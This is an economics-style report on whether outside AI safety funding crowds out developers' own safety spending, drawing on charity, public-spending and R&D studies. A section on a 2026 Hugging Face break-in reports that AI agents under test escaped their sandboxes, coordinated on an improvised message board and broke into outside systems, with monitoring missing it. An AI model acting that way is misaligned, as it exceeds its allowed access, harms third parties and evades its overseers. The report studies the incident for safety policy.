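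Research is closer to a best-shot good, because once someone has found a method that works, a worse method adds nothing. In that case one developer spends 10 and the others spend nothing. Suppose an outside team produces a solution as good as the developer could have produced for 4. The developer would still have to spend the full 10 to improve on it, which is no longer worthwhile, so it drops the project. Its effort falls by 10 in response to outside work of 4, a crowd-out rate of 2.5, and the best available solution is worse than it would have been without the outside team. If the outside solution had been worth only 3, the developer would have continued and the outside work would have been wasted.

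Real research is rarely so clear-cut, since a mediocre result may help someone else find a better one. But the prediction that people free-ride least on weakest-link goods and most on best-shot goods has experimental support. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) found this pattern in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, where subjects contributed one after another under each rule.

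### When one careless developer is enough

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) studies airlines that must decide whether to screen their passengers' bags. Screening protects an airline from bombs in the bags it checks in itself, but it has no time to examine bags transferred from other airlines, and one of those could still contain a bomb.

In their numerical example there are two airlines, and a bomb would cost an airline 1,000. Without screening, an airline has a 20% chance of loading a bomb that explodes on its own plane and a 10% chance of passing one to the other airline. (These chances are far higher than in reality.) Screening costs 185. If the other airline screens, screening saves an expected 200 and is worth paying for. If the other airline doesn't, screening saves only 180, which is less than it costs, because a bomb transferred from the other airline would sometimes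 have destroyed the plane anyway.

Each airline therefore wants to screen if and only if the other does. They may both screen, at a cost of 185 each, or both go without screening, at an expected cost of 280 each. An outsider could move them from the second outcome to the first by paying one airline slightly more than 5 to screen, because the other would then find screening worthwhile without being paid. Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, extend the analysis to agents that differ from one another and work out when a change by some of them will lead the rest to change too.

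The problem is worse in a computer network, where one infected machine can infect all the others. With the same figures, Kunreuther and Heal's formula for networks implies that if no other machine is protected, the owner of one of ten machines would pay up to 77 for protection, while the owner of one of fifty would pay up to about 1.

Developers can usually choose how careful to be, so a model with degrees of care fits them better. Let s be the chance that a developer's models don't cause a catastrophe. Care costs the developer s²/2, which means that each further step costs more than the one before. It brings a private return of 0.3 for each unit of s, and a catastrophe would cost the developer 0.5. If either of two developers can cause the catastrophe, the world is safe only when neither does, which has a chance of s₁ × s₂. The first developer's payoff is

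0.3s₁ − s₁²/2 − 0.5(1 − s₁s₂)

and its best response is

s₁ = 0.3 + 0.5s₂

Each developer wants to be more careful when its rival is more careful, which makes their efforts strategic complements. If the rival is reckless, a catastrophe will probably happen whatever the developer does, so there is less point in being careful.

In equilibrium both developers choose 0.6, and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 0.36. (The numbers are only illustrative.) Suppose a new law forces the rival up to 0.8. The first developer then goes from 0.6 to 0.7, so the crowd-out rate is −0.5, and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe rises to 0.56. It would have risen only to 0.48 if the first developer had stayed at 0.6. If the rival instead dropped to 0.2, the first developer would drop to 0.4. The example ignores competition for customers, which could make a developer respond quite differently to a careful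 rival.

### A check behind the developer

Kunreuther and Heal contrast the airlines with vaccination. If everyone around me is vaccinated, I am unlikely to catch the disease, so I have less reason to get vaccinated myself. Similarly, an outside check that catches a developer's mistakes gives the developer less reason to take care.

Keep the same costs and benefits, but suppose there is only one developer, and an outside tester catches a share d of the dangerous models that get past it. A catastrophe now requires both the developer and the tester to fail, which has a chance of (1 − s)(1 − d). The developer's best response is

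s = 0.3 + 0.5(1 − d)

so its care falls as the tester gets better.

| Catch rate, d | Developer's care, s | Chance of avoiding a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.88 |

A tester makes the world safer only if it catches more than 60% of dangerous models. One that catches 40% leaves the world less safe than having no tester.

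This happens even though the developer gives up only half a point of care for each point that the tester adds. Without a tester, the developer prevents a catastrophe 80% of the time. A tester with a 10% catch rate can stop only a tenth of the remaining 20%, or 2 percentage points. But the developer's care falls by 5 points, and the tester catches few of the extra mistakes.

Full crowding out depends on the developer being careful mainly to avoid the catastrophe. If its care came entirely from a private return of 0.8, its care would stay at 0.80 whatever the tester did, and a 40% catch rate would raise the chance of avoiding a catastrophe to 0.88. The tester can also give the developer a new reason to be careful if getting caught hurts the developer, through a delayed release or bad publicity. If the developer would lose 0.5 from getting caught, as much as from the catastrophe, it gains nothing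 by relying on the tester and its care stays at 0.80. If it would lose more, the tester makes it more careful.

Weak regulation can backfire in a similar way. Tsoy discusses a model by Laufer and colleagues (2025) in which a weak safety rule reduces safety when one AI provider supplies one firm. Tsoy doesn't find this effect, and attributes the difference to how the two models treat investment costs, competition and bargaining. Whether a weak rule reduces safety therefore depends on factors that nobody has yet measured at AI companies.

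| Condition | What happens to the developer's own effort |
|---|---|
| Only the developer's own work earns the private return | Partial crowding out; the rate was 0.19 in the example |
| Outside work can supply the same private return | Up to full crowding out |
| A match or subsidy that applies to the developer's last dollar | Little or no crowding out, and possibly crowding in |
| A match whose limit developers will reach, or a subsidy taken from a fixed safety budget | The same as for an unconditional gift |
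| Outside hiring raises researchers' pay | More crowding out |
| Only contributors know their own wealth or costs | The rate can be below 1, exactly 1 or above 1 |
| Safety depends on the least careful developer | Crowding in, if the lowest effort can rise |
| Safety depends on the single best result | No effect or the end of the developer's project; the rate can exceed 1 |
| Either of two developers can cause the catastrophe | Crowding in; the rate was −0.5 in the example |
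| An outside check catches the developer's mistakes | Crowding out, and a weak check can make a catastrophe more likely |
| An outside check that makes mistakes costly for the developer | Less crowding out, or crowding in if the cost is high enough |

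## How much crowding out has been measured in charity, public spending and research?

Economists' estimates of crowd-out rates for charities, local governments and companies that do research range from more than full crowding out to strong crowding in. The estimates vary partly because governments and foundations tend to give to causes that are already attracting money, which makes their grants look more helpful than they are. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter decides who gets the outside money.

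### Taxing students in a laboratory

In *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, Andreoni (1993) put 108 economics students into groups of three. In each round, each student had seven tokens and could put any number into a common fund. Andreoni set the payoffs so that the Nash equilibrium was for each student to contribute three tokens and earn 61 cents. If all three had contributed six, they would have earned 109 cents each.

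Some of the students had to pay a tax of two tokens into the fund and chose how much more to give. The equilibrium was still three tokens each, including the tax, so the theory predicts that taxed students will add one token and untaxed students will give three.

The untaxed students gave 2.78 tokens on average. The taxed students gave 1.35 on top of their tax of 2, for a total of 3.35. The tax therefore reduced voluntary giving by 1.43, a crowd-out rate of about 0.71. The rate rose to 0.84 in the last round before the groups changed, when students had no more rounds with the same partners. Two more sessions, in which Andreoni presented the taxed students' choices differently, gave almost the same result.

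Andreoni had tried to make full crowding out as likely as possible. The fund supported no good cause, and nobody knew who had given what. He suggests that crowding out was still incomplete because some students liked contributing. The tax may also have encouraged giving by guaranteeing that each student's partners would put in at least two tokens, which gave a generous student less reason to fear being exploited. A legal minimum for safety work might reassure AI developers in the same way, but the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

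Other laboratory experiments have found crowding out closer to complete. Sutter and Weck-Hannemann (2004), in *An Experimental Test of the Public Goods Crowding Out Hypothesis when Taxation Is Endogenous*, repeated Andreoni's conditions and found almost full crowding out. *Crowding Out Voluntary Contributions to Public Goods* reports an experiment that used two sizes of tax and changed the groups after every round. Two of its three comparisons were consistent with full crowding out, and the exception was the one most like Andreoni's.

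De Wit and Bekkers (2017), in *Government support and charitable donations*, pooled many such experiments and found an average crowding-out rate of 0.64. De Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking, in *Crowding-out or crowding-in*, give a 95% confidence interval of 0.58 to 0.70 for that average.

### Charities that ask for less

Outside the laboratory, studies find no crowding out on average. In the non-experimental studies that De Wit and Bekkers pooled, an extra dollar of government support is associated with 6 cents more in donations.

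De Wit and colleagues offer some reasons for the gap. A laboratory group is small, and its members are almost certain to notice the tax. Outside the laboratory there are many donors, and they know very little about how much the government gives to the charities they support, so they can't respond to it.

The gap may also arise because grants and gifts tend to rise together. Andreoni and Payne (2011) show how much this can matter in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, which uses the tax returns of 8,062 American charities, most of them in human services. When they simply followed each charity over time, an extra dollar of government grants was associated with 2.5 cents more in donations.

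Andreoni and Payne then looked for changes in grants that had nothing to do with a charity's popularity. The seniority of a state's members of Congress affects how much federal money its charities receive, but shouldn't affect how generous local donors feel. Using only the differences in grants that seniority (the "instrumental variable") predicts, they found that an extra dollar of grants reduced donations by 76 cents.

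This estimate is much less certain than the laboratory average, with a standard error that implies a 95% range of about 0.18 to 1.34. Seniority also predicted grants only weakly, and charities unexpectedly received less when their state's representatives were more senior. Andreoni and Payne suggest that senior members may secure money for their states through other programmes instead. The estimate also depends on which charities are included. Leaving out one type at a time gives rates between 0.55 and 0.77, but adding environmental charities raises the rate to 1.26.

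Andreoni and Payne also examined whether donations fell because donors chose to give less or because charities asked for less. For each extra dollar of grants, charities cut their fundraising by 14 cents. A dollar of fundraising brings in about $5.64, so the cut cost them 80 cents in donations. That is slightly more than the total fall of 76 cents, which suggests that the grants themselves didn't make donors give less and may even have led them to give slightly more. After a $1,000 grant, a charity loses $757 in donations but saves $141 in fundraising costs, so it has $384 more to spend on its services.

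*Do Government Grants to Private Charities Crowd Out Giving or Fund-raising?* (2003) found that an extra $1,000 of grants cut fundraising by $54 at 534 social service charities and by $265 at 233 arts organisations. Andreoni explains that many charities set a target for the year and more or less stop raising money once they reach it. He also describes a study of more than 13,000 Canadian charities in which grants crowded out private giving almost dollar for dollar. Direct donations rose, but income from fundraising events such as gala dinners fell.

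The head of an AI company's safety team is the closest equivalent to a charity's fundraiser, because they ask executives for staff and computing power. If outside research helps the team meet its goals for the year, its head may ask for less, even though the executives would have paid for more. A funder could guard against this kind of crowding out. Andreoni and Payne point out that a government can require a charity to keep up its fundraising as a condition of a grant, though this would do little if donors were the ones cutting back.

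### Winners and losers of lottery grants

*Do grants to charities crowd out other income?* (Andreoni, Payne and Smith, 2014) used a different method and found no crowding out. It examined 5,071 applications for large grants from Britain's National Lottery. Assessors scored each application before a committee made the final decision, and charities with similar scores sometimes got different answers. The unsuccessful charities show roughly what would have happened to the winners without a grant.

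Winning a grant did not reduce charities' income from other sources. For charities with annual incomes between £100,000 and £1 million, there was some evidence that each pound of grant money raised total income by more than a pound. Most applicants wanted money for new activities, so there was often no existing funding to displace. Other donors may also have taken a grant as a sign that a little-known charity was worth supporting.

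Crowding out was greatest among charities with incomes above £5 million. Frontier developers are more like these charities than small ones, because they also have other ways to pay for what they want to do. But the typical grant was less than 1% of a large charity's income, so its effect is hard to detect.

Outside money may also change what people give to without changing how much they give. De Wit, Neumayr and colleagues (2026), in *Does Public Funding Discourage or Shift Private Philanthropic Donation?*, compared 19 countries and found no link between government spending and the amount people donated. But where governments spent more on health and social protection, more people donated to the environment, international aid and culture. A developer relieved of one kind of safety work might similarly move to another, although, unlike a donor with a fixed charity budget, it could also put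 the money to more profitable uses.

Comparisons between countries are weak evidence of cause and effect, because countries differ in religion, wealth and much else. Most find hardly any effect of public spending on volunteering, but IZA World of Labor describes a study that followed 24 rich countries from 1981 to 2000 and found that people became less likely to volunteer when social spending rose. Better methods don't always reveal more crowding out. In nineteenth-century Britain, counties that spent more on poor relief also had richer charities. This result hardly changed when researchers used a county's distance from London as an instrumental variable for relief spending. Counties near London paid more relief to stop labourers from leaving.

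### Money that sticks where it lands

In the basic model of public goods, a gift to safety research does no more for safety than giving developers the same amount in cash. Economists have tested a very similar prediction on local governments. When a town receives a grant with no conditions, the council could pass it all on to residents as a tax cut. The council should therefore spend only as much of the grant as it would if residents' incomes had risen by the same amount, perhaps 5 or 10 cents of each dollar.

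Grants raise councils' spending by far more than standard economic theory predicts. In the studies that Hines and Thaler surveyed in 1995, each dollar of grants raised public spending by between about 25 cents and a full dollar. Economists call this the flypaper effect, because the money sticks where it hits.

*The Flypaper Effect*, a review of the explanations, considers whether voters fail to notice grants, misunderstand them or keep public and private money in separate "mental accounts". It concludes that none of these is sufficient and that the most promising explanation is political, because elected officials have their own reasons for spending the money.

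Companies have internal politics too. If a government paid a developer's safety team to do a project, the executives could cut the team's ordinary budget by the same amount. But the team's managers would have good reason to resist, and the executives might decide the cut wasn't worth a fight.

Helm and Stuhler conclude in *The Dynamic Response of Municipal Budgets to Revenue Shocks* that the flypaper effect is mainly short-run. They studied German municipalities whose grants changed because a census had corrected their official populations, which had nothing to do with what the municipalities wanted to spend. The municipalities took up to five years to adjust their spending to a gain in revenue and more than a decade to adjust their taxes. Developers can change a budget much faster than a town can change its taxes, but a study done a few months after a grant could still miss most of the crowding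 out.

Knight (2002) found that American states cut their own highway spending by about as much as they received in federal highway grants, so the grants did not increase total highway spending. Grants tend to be larger where a state already wants more roads, so he used the political power of each state's members of Congress as an instrumental variable to separate the effect of the grants from that demand.

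### Rules against replacing your own money

Governments often forbid recipients to use grants to replace their own spending. American school districts, for example, receive federal money under Title I to educate poor children, and by law this money must add to state and local funds rather than replace them.

The rule is hard to enforce, because nobody can observe what a district would have spent without the grant. Since 2015 the law has instead required districts to divide their state and local money among schools without regard to which ones receive Title I funds. A district can meet this requirement and still spend less of its own money on every school. A separate rule generally requires it to maintain at least 90% of its earlier spending, but the district can still forgo increases it would otherwise have made.

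Gordon (2004) studied how school spending responded when new census figures on child poverty suddenly changed Title I grants. At first, an extra dollar of grants raised school spending by about a dollar. Within three years, local governments had cut their own contributions so much that she could no longer detect any increase in total spending. Title I's rule against using grants to replace state and local money didn't prevent crowding out, although districts might have cut faster without it.

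A similar rule for AI developers would have the same weakness. Suppose a developer with 20 safety researchers plans to have 30 next year, and it accepts a grant on condition that it doesn't shrink the team. It can cancel all ten hires and still meet the condition. The condition also applies only to developers that take the money, not to those that merely use published research.

### Public money and company research

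Companies do research for profit and can use some of one another's results, so they resemble AI developers more closely than charities or towns do. But the effect of government support on their research is hard to measure, because governments tend to support promising companies in promising fields, and those companies would probably have increased their research anyway.

In 2000, David, Hall and Toole reviewed 33 studies of public and private research spending. Eleven found that public money mainly replaced private money, including 9 of the 19 studies of individual companies but only 2 of the 14 studies of whole industries or countries. The wider studies may have picked up benefits, such as useful discoveries, to companies that received no public money. A common cause, such as a scientific breakthrough, may also have raised both kinds of spending and been mistaken for crowding in.

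More recent work is mostly favourable to public funding. The American think tank ITIF (2013) describes a World Bank analysis by Correa, Andres and Borja-Vega of nearly 40 papers published between 2004 and 2011. The papers' methods and the types of funding varied widely, but overall, government funding significantly increased companies' investment in research.

Studying defence budgets is one way to avoid the problem of common causes, because defence research budgets rise and fall largely because of wars and threats. When a country's budget grows, the industries that usually receive a large share of it get more money, whether or not their own prospects have improved. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) uses the funding changes predicted from budgets and usual shares as an instrumental variable, with data on industries in many rich countries and individual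 companies in France.

An earlier version of Moretti and colleagues' study found that a 10% increase in government-funded research leads to a 5% to 6% increase in privately funded research within the same industry or company. The crowd-out rate these percentages imply depends on how much the government and companies each spend. If companies spend $100 million and the government spends $50 million, an extra $5 million from the government leads companies to spend $5 million to $6 million more, a crowd-out rate between −1 and −1.2. If the government also spends $100 million, it takes an extra $10 million to produce the same increase, so the rate is between −0.5 and −0.6.

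ITIF (2019) did this calculation for the United States with a somewhat lower estimate of 4.3%. It concluded that defence research had brought in about as much private research as the government paid for, which is a crowding-out rate of about −1.

Public funding for defence research may attract more private money than most public research funding does, because a company that does well in the research can hope to sell the resulting weapons or aircraft to the same government. Governments that fund AI safety research don't usually promise to buy anything afterwards.

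The effect of grants to ordinary companies can depend on the recipient's size. Bronzini and Iachini (2014) studied a programme in northern Italy that funded companies' research proposals if they scored above a minimum, and compared companies just above the cutoff with those just below it. Small companies that won grants raised their investment by roughly the amount of the grant, so they had not cut their own spending. Larger companies invested no more than they would have without the grant, which implies a crowd-out rate of about 1. This may be because small companies can lack the cash for a good project that large ones could usually fund themselves.

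### The price of a researcher

Most research spending goes on salaries, and the number of scientists and engineers grows slowly, so public funding can drive up their pay. Using American data, Goolsbee (1998) found that federal research spending raised their pay significantly, especially in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He calculated that the usual estimates of how much research the government gets for its money could be 30% to 50% too high. Companies that received no federal money had to pay the higher salaries too, so they could afford less research.

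Studies that count dollars miss crowding out that happens through higher pay. Suppose a developer spends $50 million a year on 50 safety researchers. New outside institutes then hire 10 researchers, and the competition raises everyone's pay by 10%. If the developer keeps its budget at $50 million, it can afford only about 45.5 researchers. The crowd-out rate is zero in dollars, because the developer's spending hasn't changed, but about 0.45 in researchers, because it loses about 4.5 researchers when the institutes hire 10.

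The figures are invented, and 10% may be too much or too little. The same problem affects the evidence for crowding in. Moretti and colleagues find that companies spend more on research after a rise in defence funding, but some of the increase may be higher pay for the same people.

Pay should matter less as more people train for the field. It may also matter less if AI systems take over more of the research, although developers and outside researchers would then compete for computing power.

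### Which findings apply to AI developers?

| Setting | Who received the outside money | Approximate crowd-out rate |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiments, pooled by De Wit and Bekkers | A common fund | 0.64 |
| Non-experimental studies of charity, pooled by De Wit and Bekkers | Charities or government programmes | −0.06 |
| American charities, Andreoni and Payne | The charities | 0.76 |
| British charities with incomes of £100,000 to £1 million, Andreoni and colleagues | The charities | Below 0 |
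| American highways, Knight | State governments | 1 |
| American schools, Gordon | School districts | 0 at first, about 1 within three years |
| Italian companies, Bronzini and Iachini | The companies | 0 for small companies, 1 for larger ones |
| American defence research, ITIF | Mostly companies and public laboratories | −1 |

These studies don't support a single range for AI developers. An average would depend mainly on how many studies of each kind were included. De Wit and colleagues similarly think it isn't very useful to look for a single crowding-out effect, even within charity.

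In some ways, frontier developers resemble the students in Andreoni's laboratory more than they resemble ordinary donors, because they are few and follow one another's published research closely. Donors may not respond to government grants because they don't know about them. Developers are more likely to know what an AI safety funder supports, so ignorance is less likely to stop them from cutting their own safety spending in response. But a developer's safety budget also depends partly on the need to impress customers and avoid lawsuits, which Andreoni's students did not face.

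The size of frontier developers also suggests more crowding out, at least for work they already wanted to do. The Italian result is the clearest evidence of this risk, and the British one is consistent with it. Neither is much evidence about research that a developer would never have funded.

Most of the studies in the table measure the effect of giving money to an organisation. Outside safety work usually reaches a developer as a published method, a test result or a rival's example, rather than as money. This difference might well make crowding out worse. De Wit and Bekkers found that studies of direct government spending were more likely to detect crowding out than studies of subsidies to charities, which surprised them because earlier writers had expected the opposite.

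The closest evidence on how companies respond when they can use research that others were funded to do is more encouraging. Moretti and colleagues found that when one country's government pays for more research in an industry, companies in the same industry abroad increase their own research, presumably because they learn something that makes further work worthwhile.

However, the study counts all of a company's research together. An AI developer could respond to a new safety technique by spending more on model capabilities, because it can now sell products that were previously too unreliable. Its total research would rise even if it cut its safety team. This would count as crowding in by the measure used in the defence studies, but as crowding out by the definition used for AI safety.

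The speed of AI development also makes crowding out hard to measure. School districts took three years to offset their grants, and a frontier developer may have changed its budget several times in that period. A funder that compares the safety team before and after a grant will mostly measure the company's growth.

Funders also respond to developers. De Wit and colleagues cite evidence that American governments give less to universities that attract more private donations. If foundations likewise move away from safety problems that developers have started working on, there will be little outside work on the problems developers work on most. That pattern would look like crowding out even if no developer had cut a project because of a grant.

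An AI safety funder could deal with both problems by copying the British lottery study. It would need to keep the scores it gave to research proposals, then compare topics that narrowly won funding with topics that narrowly missed it. If developers later did much less work on the funded topics than on the unfunded ones, the grants probably displaced some of their work.

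## Has developers' own safety effort fallen as outside effort has grown?

Governments and foundations pay for more AI safety work than they did a few years ago. It is hard to say whether developers now do less safety work themselves, because they publish few figures and much of the evidence concerns OpenAI. In 2023 OpenAI promised computing power to one research team, but it gave the team far less than that and closed it in 2024. In the summer of 2026 it added expensive precautions and paused some of its training. Both changes have likely causes other than outside safety work.

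### OpenAI's 20% promise

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, Superalignment, to look for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never got close to that amount. Six people familiar with the team's work said that executives routinely refused its requests for more chips. In May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had resigned, OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 and gave its members other jobs in the company. A later New Yorker investigation, as summarised by Tech Brew, put the team's share of computing power at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

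Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to his questions. One source said that nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it closed the team.

Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, safety's share of its compute could have fallen steeply, because the 20% referred only to compute the company had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units and OpenAI had 400 units two years later, the 20 promised units would have been 5% of the new total.

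OpenAI's safety effort may also have fallen less than the end of Superalignment suggests. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, said at the time that it would emphasize testing models under development much more than theories about future ones. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that many people at OpenAI worked on safety, mostly on practical risks such as hate speech and biological weapons. OpenAI may therefore have moved some of its effort from research to precaution.

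Kahn does not give outside research as a reason for the team's shortage of compute. Most of his sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when one of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever, voted to fire Altman and Altman returned within days. Sutskever had been the only member with enough influence to get the team its compute. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start.

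### Staff, papers, testing and spending

Most public information about safety staff is about people leaving. Fortune (2024) named eight researchers who had left OpenAI, including its cofounder John Schulman. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* mentions more departures by August 2026, including the head of ethics and several senior alignment researchers. These reports can't show whether a team has shrunk, because the hiring of lesser-known researchers usually doesn't make the news.

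Published papers are easier to count, but developers don't publish all their safety research. *On closed-door AI safety research* gathers accounts from several companies. French-Owen said that most of OpenAI's safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that the company publishes most of its research on extinction-level risks, but Steven Adler, a former employee, remembered resistance to publishing work that drew attention to those risks. An Anthropic researcher said that colleagues are generally very free to publish, although writing a paper takes time from other work. These are a few people's impressions and don't establish a trend. If a developer publishes fewer safety papers, it may be doing less research or just sharing less of it.

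The time a developer spends testing a model before release has become a poor measure of how careful the developer is, partly because some models are dangerous before they are released. OpenAI built the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in for internal use only, so this measure would leave it out. Developers also use AI agents to run some of their tests, so a week of testing in 2026 may include more tests than a month did in 2023.

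Securities filings need not show how much a developer spends on safety, because American accounting rules require companies to report only their total spending on research and development. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before a planned sale of shares to the public, describes a legal duty to balance stockholders' financial interests with the responsible development of AI, but that duty sets no minimum for safety spending. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing plays down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. Companies have good reason to do that when selling shares, and to exaggerate their commitment when announcing a new safety team.

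### How outside effort has grown

Growth outside the companies is easier to document because funders announce their grants. Recent examples are the British government's Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution. These announcements are at best a rough guide to that growth. A new institute may take years to spend its money, and if it hires people who were already doing safety research at universities, outside effort grows by less than its budget suggests.

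Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, about 800 times the Resolution grant. The grant barely changes what such a company can afford. If it crowds out the company's own work, it will probably do so by producing results that make some of that work unnecessary. The effect may also be too small to see in the company's total spending, as it was for the large British charities that won lottery grants.

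### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. The models worked as agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), without many of the safeguards in OpenAI's products. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were stuck got onto the internet, shared discoveries on an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face while looking for solutions.

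OpenAI had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It covered many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI believes the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Staff also had earlier warnings. One team noticed an agent using a message board in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert on June 27, after which on-call staff decided the test could continue. The size of OpenAI's safety budget would not have revealed these failures.

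After the break-in, OpenAI took more precautions and slowed some of its training. It paused reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer, then restarted it on August 28 under stricter security requirements. It also moved staff to security, safety and alignment, though it didn't say how many or for how long.

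OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing in which its more capable models use tools. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute (the compute used to run models) that it covers. This is a different measure from the 20% in the 2023 promise. If the monitored work uses 10 of every 100 chips, monitoring it takes 2 more. As The Next Web points out, OpenAI hasn't said what share of its total compute it monitors, so outsiders can't calculate how much of the total goes to monitoring. OpenAI later extended the monitoring to customers' use of its Astra model with tools, and says this takes a significant amount of compute.

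It isn't clear how much of this OpenAI would have done without the break-in. On August 7 the company concluded that Astra, which it hadn't yet released, might be capable of extremely serious cyberattacks, and it gives this as a separate reason for the new safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company stressed it was raising its standards as models became more capable, not only because of the breach. But Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident* quotes Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research, as saying that everything the company was doing was to prevent another incident like the one at Hugging Face.

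### Why the two trends don't give a crowd-out rate

The break-in also led to more outside safety work. OpenAI (2026) announced in July that METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, would assess how the models had behaved. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped with the technical investigation, although its work counts as OpenAI's own effort if OpenAI paid for it. Outside effort and OpenAI's own effort therefore rose within weeks of each other, and the break-in explains much of both increases.

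Suppose, with invented figures, that outsiders added 5 researcher-years after the incident and OpenAI added 20, but that OpenAI would have added 23 if it had needed to do the outsiders' work itself. The outsiders then displaced 3 researcher-years of OpenAI's effort, so the true crowd-out rate is 3/5, or 0.6. Dividing OpenAI's increase by the outsiders' increase would instead give a rate of −4, which wrongly suggests very strong crowding in.

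More capable models have a similar effect. As models get better at hacking, developers need stronger security, governments want more testing and foundations find it easier to justify grants. All three may spend more every year even if each would have spent even more without the others.

The trends can also suggest crowding out where there was none. A foundation that saw OpenAI close its Superalignment team might have decided to fund similar research elsewhere. Outside effort would then rise after OpenAI's effort fell, and anyone who looked only at yearly totals might conclude that the foundation had crowded out OpenAI, even though OpenAI's cut had led to the grant.

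### What a valid test needs

To measure crowding out, a researcher needs a change in outside work that affects one developer or topic but not another, and that is unrelated to the developers' own plans. For example, a foundation might lose money on its investments and cancel its grants in one field. Developers' safety work on an unaffected topic then gives an idea of what they would have done on the affected one without the cuts. Economists call this comparison difference-in-differences.

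The Hugging Face incident doesn't provide a test of this kind, even though The Next Web reports that Anthropic saw no need to slow down when OpenAI did. Comparing the two companies might show how a developer reacts to a scare, but much more changed at OpenAI than the amount of outside safety work. Anthropic was also affected. Axios reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during tests.

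Here is an invented example of a better test. A developer has 20 researchers working on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and 20 working on jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. A wealthy donor dies and leaves money to a university, which hires 10 interpretability researchers. A year later, the developer's teams look like this:

| Topic | Outside researchers added | Developer's researchers before | Developer's researchers after | Change |
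|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 10 | 20 | 26 | +6 |
| Jailbreaks | 0 | 20 | 30 | +10 |

The university seems to have crowded out some of the interpretability team's growth, even though the team still grew. The jailbreak team grew by 10, which suggests that the interpretability team would also have grown by 10 without the university's work. It grew by 6, which is 4 less, while the university added 10, so the crowd-out rate is 4/10, or 0.4.

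This calculation assumes that the two teams would have grown equally without the bequest. This is more plausible if they grew at the same pace in earlier years, but something else may have affected one of them in the year of the bequest. If a jailbreak made headlines that year, the developer might have hired extra people to deal with it, and the gap of 4 might have nothing to do with the university.

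When the teams start at different sizes, the estimated crowd-out rate can depend on whether the researcher compares the number of people added or the percentage growth. Suppose the jailbreak team had grown from 40 people to 50. It would still have added 10 people, but its growth would be only 25%. At that rate, the interpretability team would have reached 25 people. It actually reached 26, so the crowd-out rate would be −0.1 instead of 0.4. A study of AI companies should therefore report both versions or choose teams of similar size.

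Staff can also move from one topic to the other. If each team would have grown to 28 without the bequest, and the developer responded to it by moving two people from interpretability to jailbreaks, the figures would match those in the table and the test would again give a rate of 0.4. But the developer would have 56 safety researchers with or without the university's work, so its total safety effort wouldn't have fallen. The test would have measured the crowding out within interpretability but missed the equal increase in work on jailbreaks.

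Comparing two developers would avoid that problem only if the outside work reached just one of them. Published research is available to both. Government testing of one company's models is a better case, although its rival may also react to the results. There are also so few frontier developers that a single breach or huge funding round could easily hide the effect.

A study that starts when the university begins work can also miss the developer's first cuts. If the developer hears about the bequest six months earlier and stops hiring interpretability researchers, its team will already be smaller on the start date than it would otherwise have been.

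### Relabelled work and unpublished research

A developer can change its safety figures without changing what its staff do, because much of the work on making models reliable could count as either safety or capabilities. For instance, OpenAI trains its models not to cheat on tasks, which may help prevent another break-in but also makes them more useful to customers. Tech Brew quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", which could include many kinds of work.

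Suppose the developer in the invented example starts counting four of its product engineers as interpretability researchers. The interpretability team now appears to have grown to 30 people, the same as the jailbreak team, and the measured crowd-out rate falls from 0.4 to zero. If the developer counts the four engineers in the jailbreak team instead, that team appears to have 34 people and the measured rate doubles to 0.8. The errors cancel out only if the developer adds the same number of relabeled engineers to each team.

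A topic that attracts outside money is often fashionable, so a developer may be especially keen to apply its name to their own work. Researchers could reduce this problem by defining safety work before they see the data, then classifying each project by what the staff do, without knowing which topics outsiders had funded.

Counting published papers can mislead when developers keep some of their research secret. Suppose each team in the example produces one paper for every two researchers, so the interpretability team goes from 10 papers to 13. If the developer withholds 5 of the 13, it publishes only 8, and the count falls even though the team has grown.

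*On closed-door AI safety research* suggests several commercial reasons for holding back results, which it describes as speculative. A developer might want to be the only one that customers trust, or to have a head start if governments tighten the rules. It might also want to avoid criticism for not using a technique that it considers too expensive. The essay cites interviews from the self-driving car industry in which people described safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

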